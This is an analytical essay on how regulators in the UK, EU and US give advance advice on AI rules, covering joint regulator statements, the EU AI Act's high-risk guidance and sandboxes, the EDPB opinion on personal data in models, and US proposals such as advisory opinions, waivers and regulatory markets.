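At the end of October 2026, the forum's web page for DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) still had a link at the foot inviting applications to the hub, which is weak evidence that the regulators are still taking questions. The forum has also run a Thematic Innovation Hub, which invites companies to discuss one subject together. Its first series was about AI agents. According to DRCF, participants said that data protection rules took a long time to work through, and that start-ups, sole traders and other small organisations particularly needed guidance. These discussions can show regulators which questions many companies share, but they do not give any participant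 an answer about its own product.

### The letter to ministers

On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping for their users. It explained how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators would work together on them. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and business, and the minister for AI. The letter described their joint work and what they expected of companies bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

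The letter also contained a complaint that, while some companies had approached the regulators in good time and cooperated, others had come late or had not been open with every regulator concerned. Tom Loosemore, who helped to set up the British government's digital service, quotes this passage in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026). He reads the letter as a warning to the large technology companies, which had launched agents in the UK or were about to, and gives Meta's Muse as an example.

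The complaint is the regulators' account, and it does not establish why some companies held back. A company racing to launch before its competitors may not have wanted to wait. An early conversation is also less formal than a request for a ruling. But the complaint still raises a doubt about any system of advance advice, because the products raised new questions for several regulators at once, and the joint hub was meant for that situation.

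Loosemore welcomed the letter but criticised the government for saying nothing similar about its own services. The regulators are mainly concerned with harm to consumers. If someone's agent makes a mistake in a benefit application, the consequences may be far more serious than those of a bad purchase. Loosemore knew of no senior official who had published a position on such agents. A developer with a question about such agents would need an answer from the government departments that run the services, because the four regulators cannot answer for them.

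### Why a company might not ask

A company that asks for an opinion letter in Colorado has to tell the attorney general, the main enforcer of the state's Privacy Act, who it is and what it is planning, even if the published letter does not name it. If the attorney general declines to answer, the company has revealed its plan and gained no defence.

An unfavourable answer leaves a company worse off than a competitor that never asked, because the company can hardly plead an honest mistake afterwards. Colorado's promise to concentrate on "intentional" violations of its AI rules could strengthen the incentive not to ask, since a company that went ahead after a warning would look like a deliberate offender. The protection of an opinion letter therefore appeals most to a company that already expects a favourable answer.

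Halakha gives people a different reason to ask for a ruling. The directors of the Jews' Hospital in New York consulted Nathan Adler because they wanted to know what was permitted. Some companies also want to do the right thing, but a company mainly concerned with liability will weigh the value of an answer against the risk of drawing attention to itself.

An organisation's size probably also affects whether it seeks advice. The small organisations in the forum's discussions wanted clarity and often cannot afford specialist lawyers. A large developer can afford to hire its own lawyers and to defend a product that is already popular. But Salesforce, a large American software company, took part in the forum's series on AI agents and praised the regulators' approach. It was helping to shape policy, so it had less at stake than a company asking permission for a doubtful product.

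If companies with the hardest questions stay away, the published answers will mostly concern products that were already fairly safe. Later readers could then think the authority reads the law more leniently than it does, as readers of the IRS's letter rulings may.

Regulators can reduce the problem by letting askers stay unnamed at first, as the SEC's investment fund division does. This works less well for AI agents, because only a few companies make the best-known ones and a regulator could easily guess which company was asking.

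Regulators can also issue guidance without being asked. Colorado's attorney general may issue interpretive guidance whenever it would help the public. A week after the letter to ministers, the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in financial services. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so it reaches companies that have never contacted the FCA. But a regulator writing general guidance has to anticipate how products will work, without the details a company could supply when asking about its own agent.

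## European guidance on the AI Act and on personal data in AI models

Like the FCA, the European Commission issues general guidance without waiting for a company to ask. It publishes its interpretation of the AI Act with dozens of examples and takes questions about cases the examples do not settle. In 2024 Ireland's data protection authority sent questions about personal data in AI models to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities.

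### Asking the Commission

The European Commission opened its AI Act Service Desk in October 2025. The desk's website has the text of the Act, questions and answers, and a checklist for deciding whether a system is high-risk. The Commission refers people to this site for any question about the Act, and anyone who doesn't find an answer there can submit a question. The haulage firm with the staff-training agent could therefore write to the desk.

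The published answers deal with general points. A reply to the firm could deal with its own agent, but it would be informal advice, and nothing in the Act makes such a reply binding or a defence. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave providers to classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. Providers in doubt may ask the Service Desk or the national authority. As in Colorado, a firm that asks the authority describes its plans to the body that may later investigate it.

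The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and issued a draft on 19 May, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports. It took comments until 23 July, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which still listed the text as a draft in early September. No final version seems to have appeared since.

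### A learning assistant and a pronunciation tool

Point 3(b) of the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that evaluates what people have learned. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, part of the Service Desk's website, sorts the draft's examples into high-risk systems, systems outside the category, and systems that are inside it but exempt.

One of the high-risk examples is a learning assistant that reports on each student at the end of every unit, with grades, strengths, weaknesses and advice. A tool that listens to students speak and corrects their intonation, rhythm and accent is not high-risk. Both assess students and suggest what to work on, but teachers use the assistant's reports when deciding grades at the end of the academic period, whereas only the students use the pronunciation tool's feedback.

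The Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps someone improve while they are still learning. It considers only the summative kind high-risk, because only that kind has much effect on a person's education or career.

In another example, a learning companion for students with dyslexia or autism gives teachers information they use to adapt their lessons, but is not high-risk. So a teacher may see the output, provided it does not count towards a grade. The Commission exempts a calculator that produces a final grade by averaging marks teachers have already given, because this is a narrow procedural task. The examples suggest that a system is high-risk if it makes a judgement about a learner that somebody uses to decide the learner's grade, qualification or next stage of education.

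A reader has to work out this test by comparing cases, as later rabbis did with Landau's ruling on autopsy. The Commission makes this comparison easier than the SEC's staff did in the Country Business letter, because it gives a reason for most of its examples.

The test does not fit the wording of the Act perfectly. Point 3(b) expressly includes evaluations that steer a person's learning. Software that sets harder exercises for students who do well does this, yet the European Commission puts such adaptive systems outside the category. The exclusion is sensible if the aim is to regulate only decisions with serious consequences, but a student whom the software wrongly kept on easy exercises for a year could cite the Act's wording against it.

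### The staff-training agent under the draft

The draft's broad reading of training "institutions" makes the haulage firm's agent look high-risk, but other parts of the draft point the other way.

According to the draft, educational institutions normally have accreditation or approval from a public authority, and a haulage firm has neither for its in-house training. Even if the firm counted as an institution, a quiz that only determines the next lesson is formative. Point 3(b) therefore probably does not apply.

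The closest example, in the chapter on employment, is a company that uses AI to assess employees' progress in voluntary training from their quiz results and course completion. The Commission considers this system outside point 4 because it gives feedback and recommendations only to the employee. The haulage firm's training, however, is probably compulsory, since its staff need to use the equipment. The draft has no example of compulsory training without further consequences, but it explains that training becomes legally significant when promotion, pay, grade or keeping one's job depends on it.

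| How the firm uses the agent | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Voluntary training; only the employee sees the results | Not high-risk |
| Compulsory training; only the employee sees the results, and nothing depends on them | Probably not high-risk |
| Scores go into employee files for managers to consult | Probably high-risk as an employment system |
| Promotion, pay or keeping the job depends on the scores | High-risk as an employment system |
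| The agent's tests lead to a publicly recognised certificate | Probably high-risk as an education system |

The firm could not avoid the high-risk class by having a manager approve each result, because the Commission classifies systems by their intended purpose and treats human oversight as one of the duties for high-risk systems. Splitting the work between two agents would not avoid it either. If the training agent passed its scores to another agent that recommended promotions, the Commission would treat the two as a single high-risk system.

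The draft also affects whoever sold the firm a general-purpose agent. If the seller presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking employees.

### Why a court could disagree

The European Commission states in the draft that the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. A national authority would probably follow the Commission, but a judge hearing an employee's claim would start from the Act and might give more weight to its wording on steering a person's learning.

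If the judge disagreed with the Commission, following the guidelines would not give the haulage firm a defence. It might still reduce a fine, because authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent.

Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have more legal force. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the corresponding duties. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, by October 2026. Standards also do not help a firm that is unsure whether it has the high-risk duties, because they explain how to comply with those duties.

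### How practitioners classify their own systems

Providers classify their own systems, so it matters how well they do it. *Self-Service or Not?* (2025) studied this at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner turned the Act into a web questionnaire that led users to a risk class and gave them definitions, examples, links to the law and the name of an expert to contact.

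Eleven employees first tried the tool on real projects while researchers watched their screens. One project involved detecting fights in live video from trains, and another involved planning how to take apart electric-car batteries. Then 67 other employees used an improved version on their own while the software recorded how long they spent on each question and which help they opened.

When checking the list of prohibited practices, several of the observed employees considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was intended to do, and often classified it wrongly as a result. They also struggled with terms such as "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently, so an engineer who knew the machinery definition could apply it without noticing the error. People whose systems were unfinished or had many functions found it hard to say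 what they were classifying. When unsure, some may have chosen an answer and carried on.

In the larger group, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside body to assess the system. Answering it properly requires detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws.

Users opened definitions and examples most often, and found the text of the law least useful. Only six of the 67 looked up the expert's contact details, but in the questionnaire the group rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that an expert matters a lot to the few people who need one. They recommend an official catalogue of classified examples with reasons for each step, which is close to what the Commission's draft now provides.

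The study did not measure how often people reached the wrong class. Clicking on an example shows that someone wanted help, but not that they drew the right conclusion from it. The study also covered a single company, and its data predate the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Its evidence about what confuses people is stronger than its evidence that better guidance would make them more accurate.

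### What a sandbox gives a participant

A firm that wants more than an informal reply can apply to join a regulatory sandbox. Under the AI Act, the firm and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system. The authority advises the firm on the risks and on what the Act requires. Small companies generally take part free of charge.

When the firm leaves, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did, the results and what they learned. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. Neither document certifies the firm's system, but the firm may use both to show that the system complies, and the bodies that check compliance must take them positively into account.

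The Act also protects participants from fines. If a firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them took part and gave guidance. The firm is still liable for any harm it causes others, so an employee whom the training agent treated unfairly could sue. The Act leaves it unclear how far the protection continues after the firm leaves the sandbox.

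This is stronger than anything the Service Desk offers, but few firms can use it yet. Each member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. That is four months before the duties for systems like the training agent begin, so a firm admitted to a sandbox that opens on the day of the deadline would have little time to change its product.

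In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) see the sandbox mainly as a place where regulators learn. Their paper contains no new data. It borrows a model from the sociologist James Coleman that traces influence from society down to individuals and back up. The model is called "Coleman's bathtub" after the shape of its diagram. In the paper's version, the Commission puts pressure on companies through the law, and the companies adapt. National authorities and standards bodies then collect what the companies have learned and pass it back to the Commission.

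The paper's example is a small company building recruitment software. The Act requires human oversight but does not say how much is enough for this product. The company proposes a design and a way of testing it, the authority responds, and after several rounds they agree on a provisional interpretation of the requirement. The exit report can make that interpretation available to other authorities, who can compare it with their own cases.

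Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers cannot remove legal uncertainty in advance and, within reasonable bounds, should not try. Detailed requirements that standards bodies fix too early may not suit the next generation of systems. The researchers also want technical tools that record each requirement and test in machine-readable form, so that everyone can see when the parties have settled their views.

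Their first point is much the same as Hart's, and the history of Google's brake pedal supports the second, since NHTSA took more than ten years to propose changing a requirement that had become too specific. But while regulators learn from the uncertainty, a company outside the sandbox has to decide what to build before it is resolved. The authors themselves warn that companies with more technical expertise than the regulator could push the agreed meaning in their own favour.

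Sharing the lessons from one sandbox is also harder than the paper suggests. The public can read an exit report only if both the firm and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to see it. A firm that has spent a year finding out how to comply has a commercial reason to refuse. Landau's correspondents had no comparable interest in keeping his answers private.

### Ireland's questions about personal data

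Developers find the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) hard to apply, as they do the AI Act. The GDPR covers any use of information about identifiable people, and developers train models on huge amounts of text that contains such information. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, X and other companies with their European headquarters in Ireland. In June 2024, at the commission's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI on European users' posts. In August the commission went to court over X's use of posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to suspend that use.

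National authorities disagreed on the law. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data. The GDPR lets any national authority ask the EDPB about a matter that affects more than one member state, and the Irish authority did so in September. The board adopted its answer, Opinion 28/2024, on 17 December.

| Question | The board's answer | What it left to national authorities |
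|---|---|---|
| Is a model trained on personal data anonymous? | Only if the chance of getting those data out of it is insignificant | Whether a developer's tests and records show this |
| Can a developer train a model without people's consent, on the ground of "legitimate interests"? | Yes, if it passes a three-step test | Whether a particular developer passes |
| Can a company deploy a model on the same ground? | Yes, under the same test | Whether a particular use passes |
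| If a developer trained a model unlawfully, may anyone use it? | It depends on who uses it and whether personal data remain in it | Whether the breach affects later use, and what penalty fits |

The board rejected the view that AI models never contain personal data. To decide whether a model is anonymous, an authority has to consider whether someone could extract information about the people in the training data by attacking the model directly or by asking it questions. It must take into account every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The likelihood of extraction must be "insignificant", but the board set no numerical threshold. It listed relevant evidence, such as how the developer selected and cleaned the data and how well the model resisted known attacks.

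The three-step test for legitimate interests comes from the GDPR's general rules. First, the company must have a real and lawful interest, such as building a chatbot that helps customers. Second, it must need the personal data for that purpose, so it fails the test if it could do as well with less data. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect a developer to use their data, which is doubtful if they do not know that the data are online. The company can improve its position with safeguards, such as letting people object before training starts.

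In its last answer, the board distinguishes three situations in which a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If personal data remain in the model and the same developer deploys it, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If a different company deploys such a model, it should have made appropriate checks on how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach does not affect later use. Developers thus have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. In serious cases, an authority can order a developer to delete the model.

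The opinion does not analyse the special rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which is common in text collected from the internet. It also leaves out automated decisions about people and the reuse of data that a company collected for another purpose.

### Later rulings and a proposed reform

The Irish authority applied the board's answer in May 2025, when it let the training go ahead after Meta had changed its plans and added safeguards. It also asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked. Two days later, the higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. The court drew on the board's opinion and accepted, after a summary examination, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests to use adults' public posts. Because the proceedings were urgent, this finding does not settle the question for a full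 trial.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names removed are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot find out whose they are. The case was about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, not AI. But a company that only runs another developer's model could now argue that an authority should consider what the company itself can extract from the model rather than what a skilled attacker could. That would make the board's test easier for some companies to pass than for others.

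In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. It also proposed that the GDPR state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor urged legislators not to adopt the new definition. The proposed rule on AI would change less, because the EDPB had already accepted in its opinion that legitimate interests could be a ground.

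### Answering a firm and answering an authority

The haulage firm would ask the Service Desk about one agent, to find out whether to spend money on compliance. The Irish authority asked the board for criteria that it could apply to any company and that authorities in other countries would apply too, rather than for a decision on Meta's case or X's. Developers learned from the opinion what evidence a regulator would ask for, but not whether their own models were lawful.

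The firm may ignore the Service Desk's reply at its own risk. But if a national authority does not follow an opinion of the board, another authority concerned or the Commission can refer the matter back to the board, which can then issue a binding decision. The board's opinion therefore puts more pressure on regulators than on the companies they regulate, although it will affect those companies too.

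Like the Irish authority, Leib Fischels was an authority himself when he referred a question to another, asking Landau about the London autopsy. Landau decided the case itself, whereas the EDPB left the Irish authority to decide what Meta could do, and Meta waited five more months for that decision.

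## Proposals for AI advisory rulings and the main objections

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI. In one of its six questions, it asked what kind of clarification would help most when a law plausibly covers an AI product but companies cannot tell how it applies. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives standards, guidance documents and interpretive rules as examples, all of which are addressed to everyone. It does not mention answers to individual companies, but a few of the 793 comments came close to proposing them.

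### Replies to the White House

In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, urges agencies to publish advisory opinions regularly, along with interpretive guidance and statements of their enforcement priorities. Its main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. TechNet complains that the FTC's settlements over facial recognition and consumer scoring set important precedents but gave companies little idea of what would be acceptable in future. An advisory opinion would help because the company would ask before acting. But the remedy TechNet describes in most detail is a general policy statement.

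The US Chamber of Commerce made a narrower request, closer to what the haulage firm needed. Writing for the Chamber, Richards (2025) proposed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up a quick process for confirming to a developer that a particular piece of software falls outside its rules. Richards also wanted the FDA to publish up-to-date examples of AI tools, which would spare developers of similar products from asking.

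The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) preferred clarification that agencies can give without being asked. Agencies could announce which conduct they will and will not pursue. They could also create conditional safe harbours, which protect a firm that follows specified practices from action for specified violations. The CFPB, for example, could state which tests for bias are adequate, a question it left open in both of its letters to Upstart.

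ICLE also wanted regulators to hold off on detailed AI rules until they had more evidence. It cited as a precedent a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, which kept federal oversight of launches but postponed most safety regulation until 2023. Advisory rulings would suit this strategy because each request would show regulators a real product and a doubt it had raised.

A taxpayers' group was warier of informal advice. In *Building a Coherent U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, Nabil (2025) warned that agencies can revise or withdraw such advice without due process, which discourages long-term investment. He asked agencies to distinguish it clearly from binding rules and to keep all of it in one public repository.

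A repository might be useful because agencies can remove guidance they have published online. Frazier's *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation* describes how the FTC had already taken down web pages about chatbots, children's data and the use of voice-assistant recordings to train AI. Frazier argues that removing guidance leaves the law in place but makes it harder to follow, which hurts start-ups more than large companies that can absorb an occasional fine. Readers of Landau's responsa did not have this problem, because the printed books could not be recalled.

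Neither these proposals nor the bill and academic proposal discussed next name responsa as a model. The comparison with Jewish law is an analogy, and no existing AI programme is based on it.

### A bill for waivers and a market for regulators

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would create a federal AI sandbox led by the White House science office. TechNet supported it, and TechFreedom's *On AI Regulation FCC FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority* also favours a federal sandbox. Companies would get waivers from rules that hindered them. A waiver differs from an advisory ruling because it suspends a rule without settling what the rule means. Google needed something like a waiver because its car had no brake pedal, but it did not need one to settle who counted as the driver.

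Nabil supports sandboxes but criticised this one. He thought the bill's waivers were too broad and too long, and that the bill concentrated power in the White House and had no way to turn what regulators learned into better rules. The last complaint matters most here because if a company's waiver expires and nobody has revised or explained the rule, the next company will have the same question.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has proposed a rival to both waivers and advisory rulings, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts from the fact that most knowledge of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. Governments therefore struggle to write technical requirements and leave much of the work to industry, which ends up deciding how much risk is acceptable. Her "regulatory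 markets" would divide the work differently:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
2. It licenses several private companies, called regulatory service providers, to work out how developers can achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer the law covers has to sign up with one of these providers and meet its requirements.
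4. The government checks whether each provider's methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

A developer in good standing with its provider would also be in good standing with the government, which is more than SEC staff offer in a no-action letter. The provider could also monitor a product as it changed, using staff and equipment paid for by fees and investors. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in new methods of testing and monitoring AI, which she considers a large scientific problem.

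Hadfield's nearest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. She says the resemblance is only partial. FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of measuring what they achieve.

Regulatory markets would work best where the government knows what result it wants and can measure it. The haulage firm's question was whether a company that trains its own staff is an "institution", which testing cannot answer. Upstart's case is harder still because, as Hadfield notes, the many statistical measures of bias are mutually incompatible, so a government would have to pick one before any provider could start work.

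### The earlier cases compared

The proposals leave most of the design open, including who may ask for a ruling, who else may use it and how long it stays valid. Rabbis and regulators have settled these points in very different ways.

| Case | Who asks | Who answers | Are the facts checked? | Who may rely on it | Is it published? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsum | Anyone, including other rabbis | A posek the asker trusts | Rarely; the posek works from the letter | The asker; later poskim weigh it | Often, sometimes after the author's death | No formal end; later authorities may disagree |
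| SEC no-action letter | A firm with a real plan | Agency staff | No; the letter assumes they are true | The asker, and sometimes others with similar facts | Yes, after a delay if requested | Staff withdraw it |
| IRS letter ruling | A taxpayer | Agency lawyers | The taxpayer swears to them; auditors may check later | That taxpayer only | Yes, without names | The IRS revokes it, usually only for the future |
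| NHTSA letter to Google | A car developer | The chief counsel | No; he relied on Google's description | Google, on the facts it stated | Yes | NHTSA withdrew part of it in 2020 |
| CFPB letters to Upstart | A lending platform | Bureau staff in 2017, the bureau in 2020 | Upstart ran tests and reported the results | Upstart | Yes | Upstart asked to end the second letter in 2022 |
| Colorado opinion letter | A business with a definite plan | The attorney general | Not normally | The asker; others if the attorney general agrees | Yes, with redactions | The defence fails if the facts were wrong |
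| EDPB opinion on AI models | A national authority | A board of national authorities | No; the questions were general | Authorities apply it to companies | Yes | New laws or court rulings can overtake it |

### The asker chooses the facts

In all these cases, the authority relied largely on what the asker chose to tell it. The usual reply is that askers lose the protection if their description is false. This deters lying, as does the IRS's added threat of a perjury charge, but it does much less to prevent selective emphasis. Upstart's favourable results, for example, came from comparing its model with a hypothetical traditional one.

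AI makes descriptions harder to check. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but Hadfield points out that someone who tests a chatbot through its public interface cannot tell which filters shape its answers or whether the developer has changed the model since. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed a national registry in which developers of the most advanced models would confidentially disclose their training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of. With such a registry, an agency could compare a company's request with the company's earlier disclosures and with what its competitors had found in similar models.

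Without such access, an authority can still limit the damage by basing its answer on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether managers see an employee's quiz scores. If a regulator instead accepts a company's conclusion that its model treats applicants fairly, it lets the company make the decision.

### People who do not take part

Some critics reject the premise of the White House's request, that existing laws hinder AI. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* describes those laws as a necessary protection for the people AI affects. Those people have no part in most advisory rulings. Upstart's borrowers did not see the company's request before the CFPB answered it, and John Simpson could complain about NHTSA's letter to Google only after the agency had sent it.

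Defenders can reply that an advisory ruling does not usually bind outsiders. An employee who thinks the training agent treated them unfairly can still go to court, whatever an official told the firm. But the employee can do this only if they know about the agent and have a right to sue. Colorado's Privacy Act gives private citizens no such right, so an opinion letter could settle the matter for customers who never heard of it.

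An authority could invite comments before answering a company's question, but that would take time and reveal the company's plans to its competitors. A better compromise would be to answer the company quickly and in confidence, then publish the answer and take comments before letting anyone else rely on it. This would not help people whom the company harmed in the meantime.

### Frequent askers

A company that writes to a regulator every month learns which arguments work, and the regulator gets used to seeing problems from the company's point of view. Access to guidance can be unequal even at an agency that publishes its letters, as Peirce complained about the SEC.

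Nabil's public repository would reduce this advantage by letting newcomers read the agency's answers to regular askers, especially if those answers included reasons. But the agency would still hear little from companies that never ask.

Another remedy, proposed by TechNet, is to have experts from private companies spend six to twelve months working in federal agencies, which lack people who understand AI. These experts would improve the answers, but some would be ruling on their past and future employers, which could make matters worse.

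Hadfield considers the same objection to her own proposal, since private regulators would depend on developers for their income. She accepts that they would want to please their customers, but replies that a regulator would lose its whole business if the government found that it had failed. She adds that politicians and officials also face temptations, such as campaign money and jobs in industry. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, and may well be less likely.

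Hadfield's reply depends on the government being willing to revoke a licence. If one provider served most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would leave them without a regulator. She would therefore require rules that let developers switch providers easily, and she recognises that each field needs to be large enough to support several providers. That may be hard for the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make.

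### Slow answers

Critics of slow regulators usually object to delays in deciding on exemptions. In January 2018 General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt a self-driving car based on its Chevrolet Bolt from some safety standards. According to ICLE, the agency took 15 months to seek public comments and had not decided when General Motors withdrew the petition in 2020. ICLE also reports that the Federal Aviation Administration takes 90 days on average to process a drone flight waiver. Richards mentions waits of 8 to 12 months for security approval of software, including AI models, that companies want to sell to the Defense Department.

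An interpretation should be faster than an exemption because the agency only has to decide what a rule means, not whether a product is safe enough without it. Google got its answer in twelve weeks, about a year less than General Motors waited for NHTSA just to ask for comments. Twelve weeks is still long for a company that updates its model as often as Upstart did.

The FDA has partly solved the problem of updates. Makers of medical devices normally need a new review for any significant change, which would freeze diagnostic software that learns from new cases. Guidance that the agency completed in December 2024 lets a manufacturer include in its original application a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will monitor the results. Changes within the plan do not need a new review. ICLE proposes adding a formal safe harbour for them.

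Such plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee. They would suit software that retrains every month on new scans, but would not help much with a general-purpose agent whose next version can do things its developer did not expect. In that case, the developer would have to ask again or go ahead without an answer.

### Several authorities

A company that dislikes one answer might seek another from a different authority, which the Talmud forbids once a first sage has said no. In American regulation, the more common problem is that a company has to satisfy all the authorities at once. *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance* (Nabil 2025) gives the example of an AI product that uses personal data to offer investment advice. The FTC, the CFPB, the FDIC and state regulators might all have jurisdiction over it, and a favorable letter from one would not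 stop the others from acting.

Frazier makes a similar point about state attorneys general, who may interpret similar consumer protection laws differently. If California's attorney general accepts a chatbot's disclosure and New York's does not, a company that operates in both states has to follow the stricter view or build two products. Conflicting answers therefore hurt the company asking more often than they help. The British regulators' joint hub was a sensible response to this problem, and an American version would need the states as well as federal agencies to take part.

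Shopping for lenient rulings is a more realistic danger where a company can choose its regulator. Hadfield's market would deliberately give developers that choice so they could pick the provider with the cheapest and least burdensome methods. The outcome the government requires is supposed to be a minimum standard for every provider. Where the government can measure that outcome, as with accident rates for driverless cars, it would soon identify a lax provider. But it has no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a provider with weak tests for biological weapons could for years look as good as one with strong tests.

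### Courts after *Loper Bright*

An agency's answer is worth less if a judge can ignore it. For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference after the 1984 case that established it. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view.

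How much they learn depends on the answer. Under a 1944 test that the court left in place in *Loper Bright*, judges weigh an agency's view by how carefully the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Elon describes the weight of a responsum in much the same way. The decision therefore gives agencies a practical reason to explain themselves. A judge can assess the argument in Hemmersbaugh's letter to Google, for example.

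The decision concerned statutes, however, and in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court had kept a narrow form of deference to agencies' readings of their own ambiguous regulations. That deference could help NHTSA, which writes its own safety standards, more than an agency that applies a statute directly.

A legislature can also protect askers from a court that disagrees with the agency. If a statute gives a defence to anyone who relied on an official answer in good faith, as Colorado's does, a judge can reject the official's reading and still excuse a company that followed it, though the company would have to change its conduct afterwards. An agency acting alone cannot offer as much protection. It also cannot widen its own powers by writing a letter. TechFreedom argues that the Federal Communications Commission has no authority to override state AI laws. If that is right, a company could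 not rely on a letter from the commission saying that those laws did not apply to it.

### When advice becomes permission

A voluntary procedure can become compulsory without any change in the law. Companies start to ask for rulings because others do, officials come to expect it, and a company that goes ahead without asking looks reckless.

Critics think this has happened with the most advanced AI models in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine such models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump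 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

This shows that a disclaimer is weak protection when the government that gives the advice also has a separate power to stop the product, because a company can then hardly treat a request as optional. It does not show that advisory rulings inevitably become licences, since examining a model before release is different from answering a question about a rule.

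One safeguard would be to have an office with no power over the product answer the questions. It could be frank, and companies would have less to fear from asking. But it could not promise that anyone else would hold off on enforcement, so its answers would protect the asker less. Publishing the answers would avoid this trade-off. If the government had to give written reasons whenever it objected to a model, other developers could see which risks it cared about, and courts and the public could see whether it had treated companies alike.

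If people want a licensing system for the most dangerous models, the legislature should create one openly, with criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. A company gets none of these from an informal conversation with officials.

### The Justice Department's guidance

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department told companies how its prosecutors will judge their use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that in the nine-page memo the department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI's development or deployment. According to its cover page, the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology, testing method or compliance structure. The memo calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that name, as Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call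 AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme, meaning its internal controls against breaking the law, when they decide whether to bring charges. Under the guidance, they may ask what an AI system is allowed to do, how the company tracks risks and how managers learn of incidents. Instructing a system to "follow the law" is not enough to prove that the controls work. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors may give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct, especially if the company found the problem early and reported it.

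The Department of Justice (2026) presents the guidance as a source of "predictability", and it gives companies a better idea of what to document. It may also become more demanding in practice than its disclaimers suggest. One of the officials who announced it encouraged companies to limit what their agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. These steps are voluntary, but a company's lawyers will probably advise taking them because the official works for the department that decides whether to prosecute.

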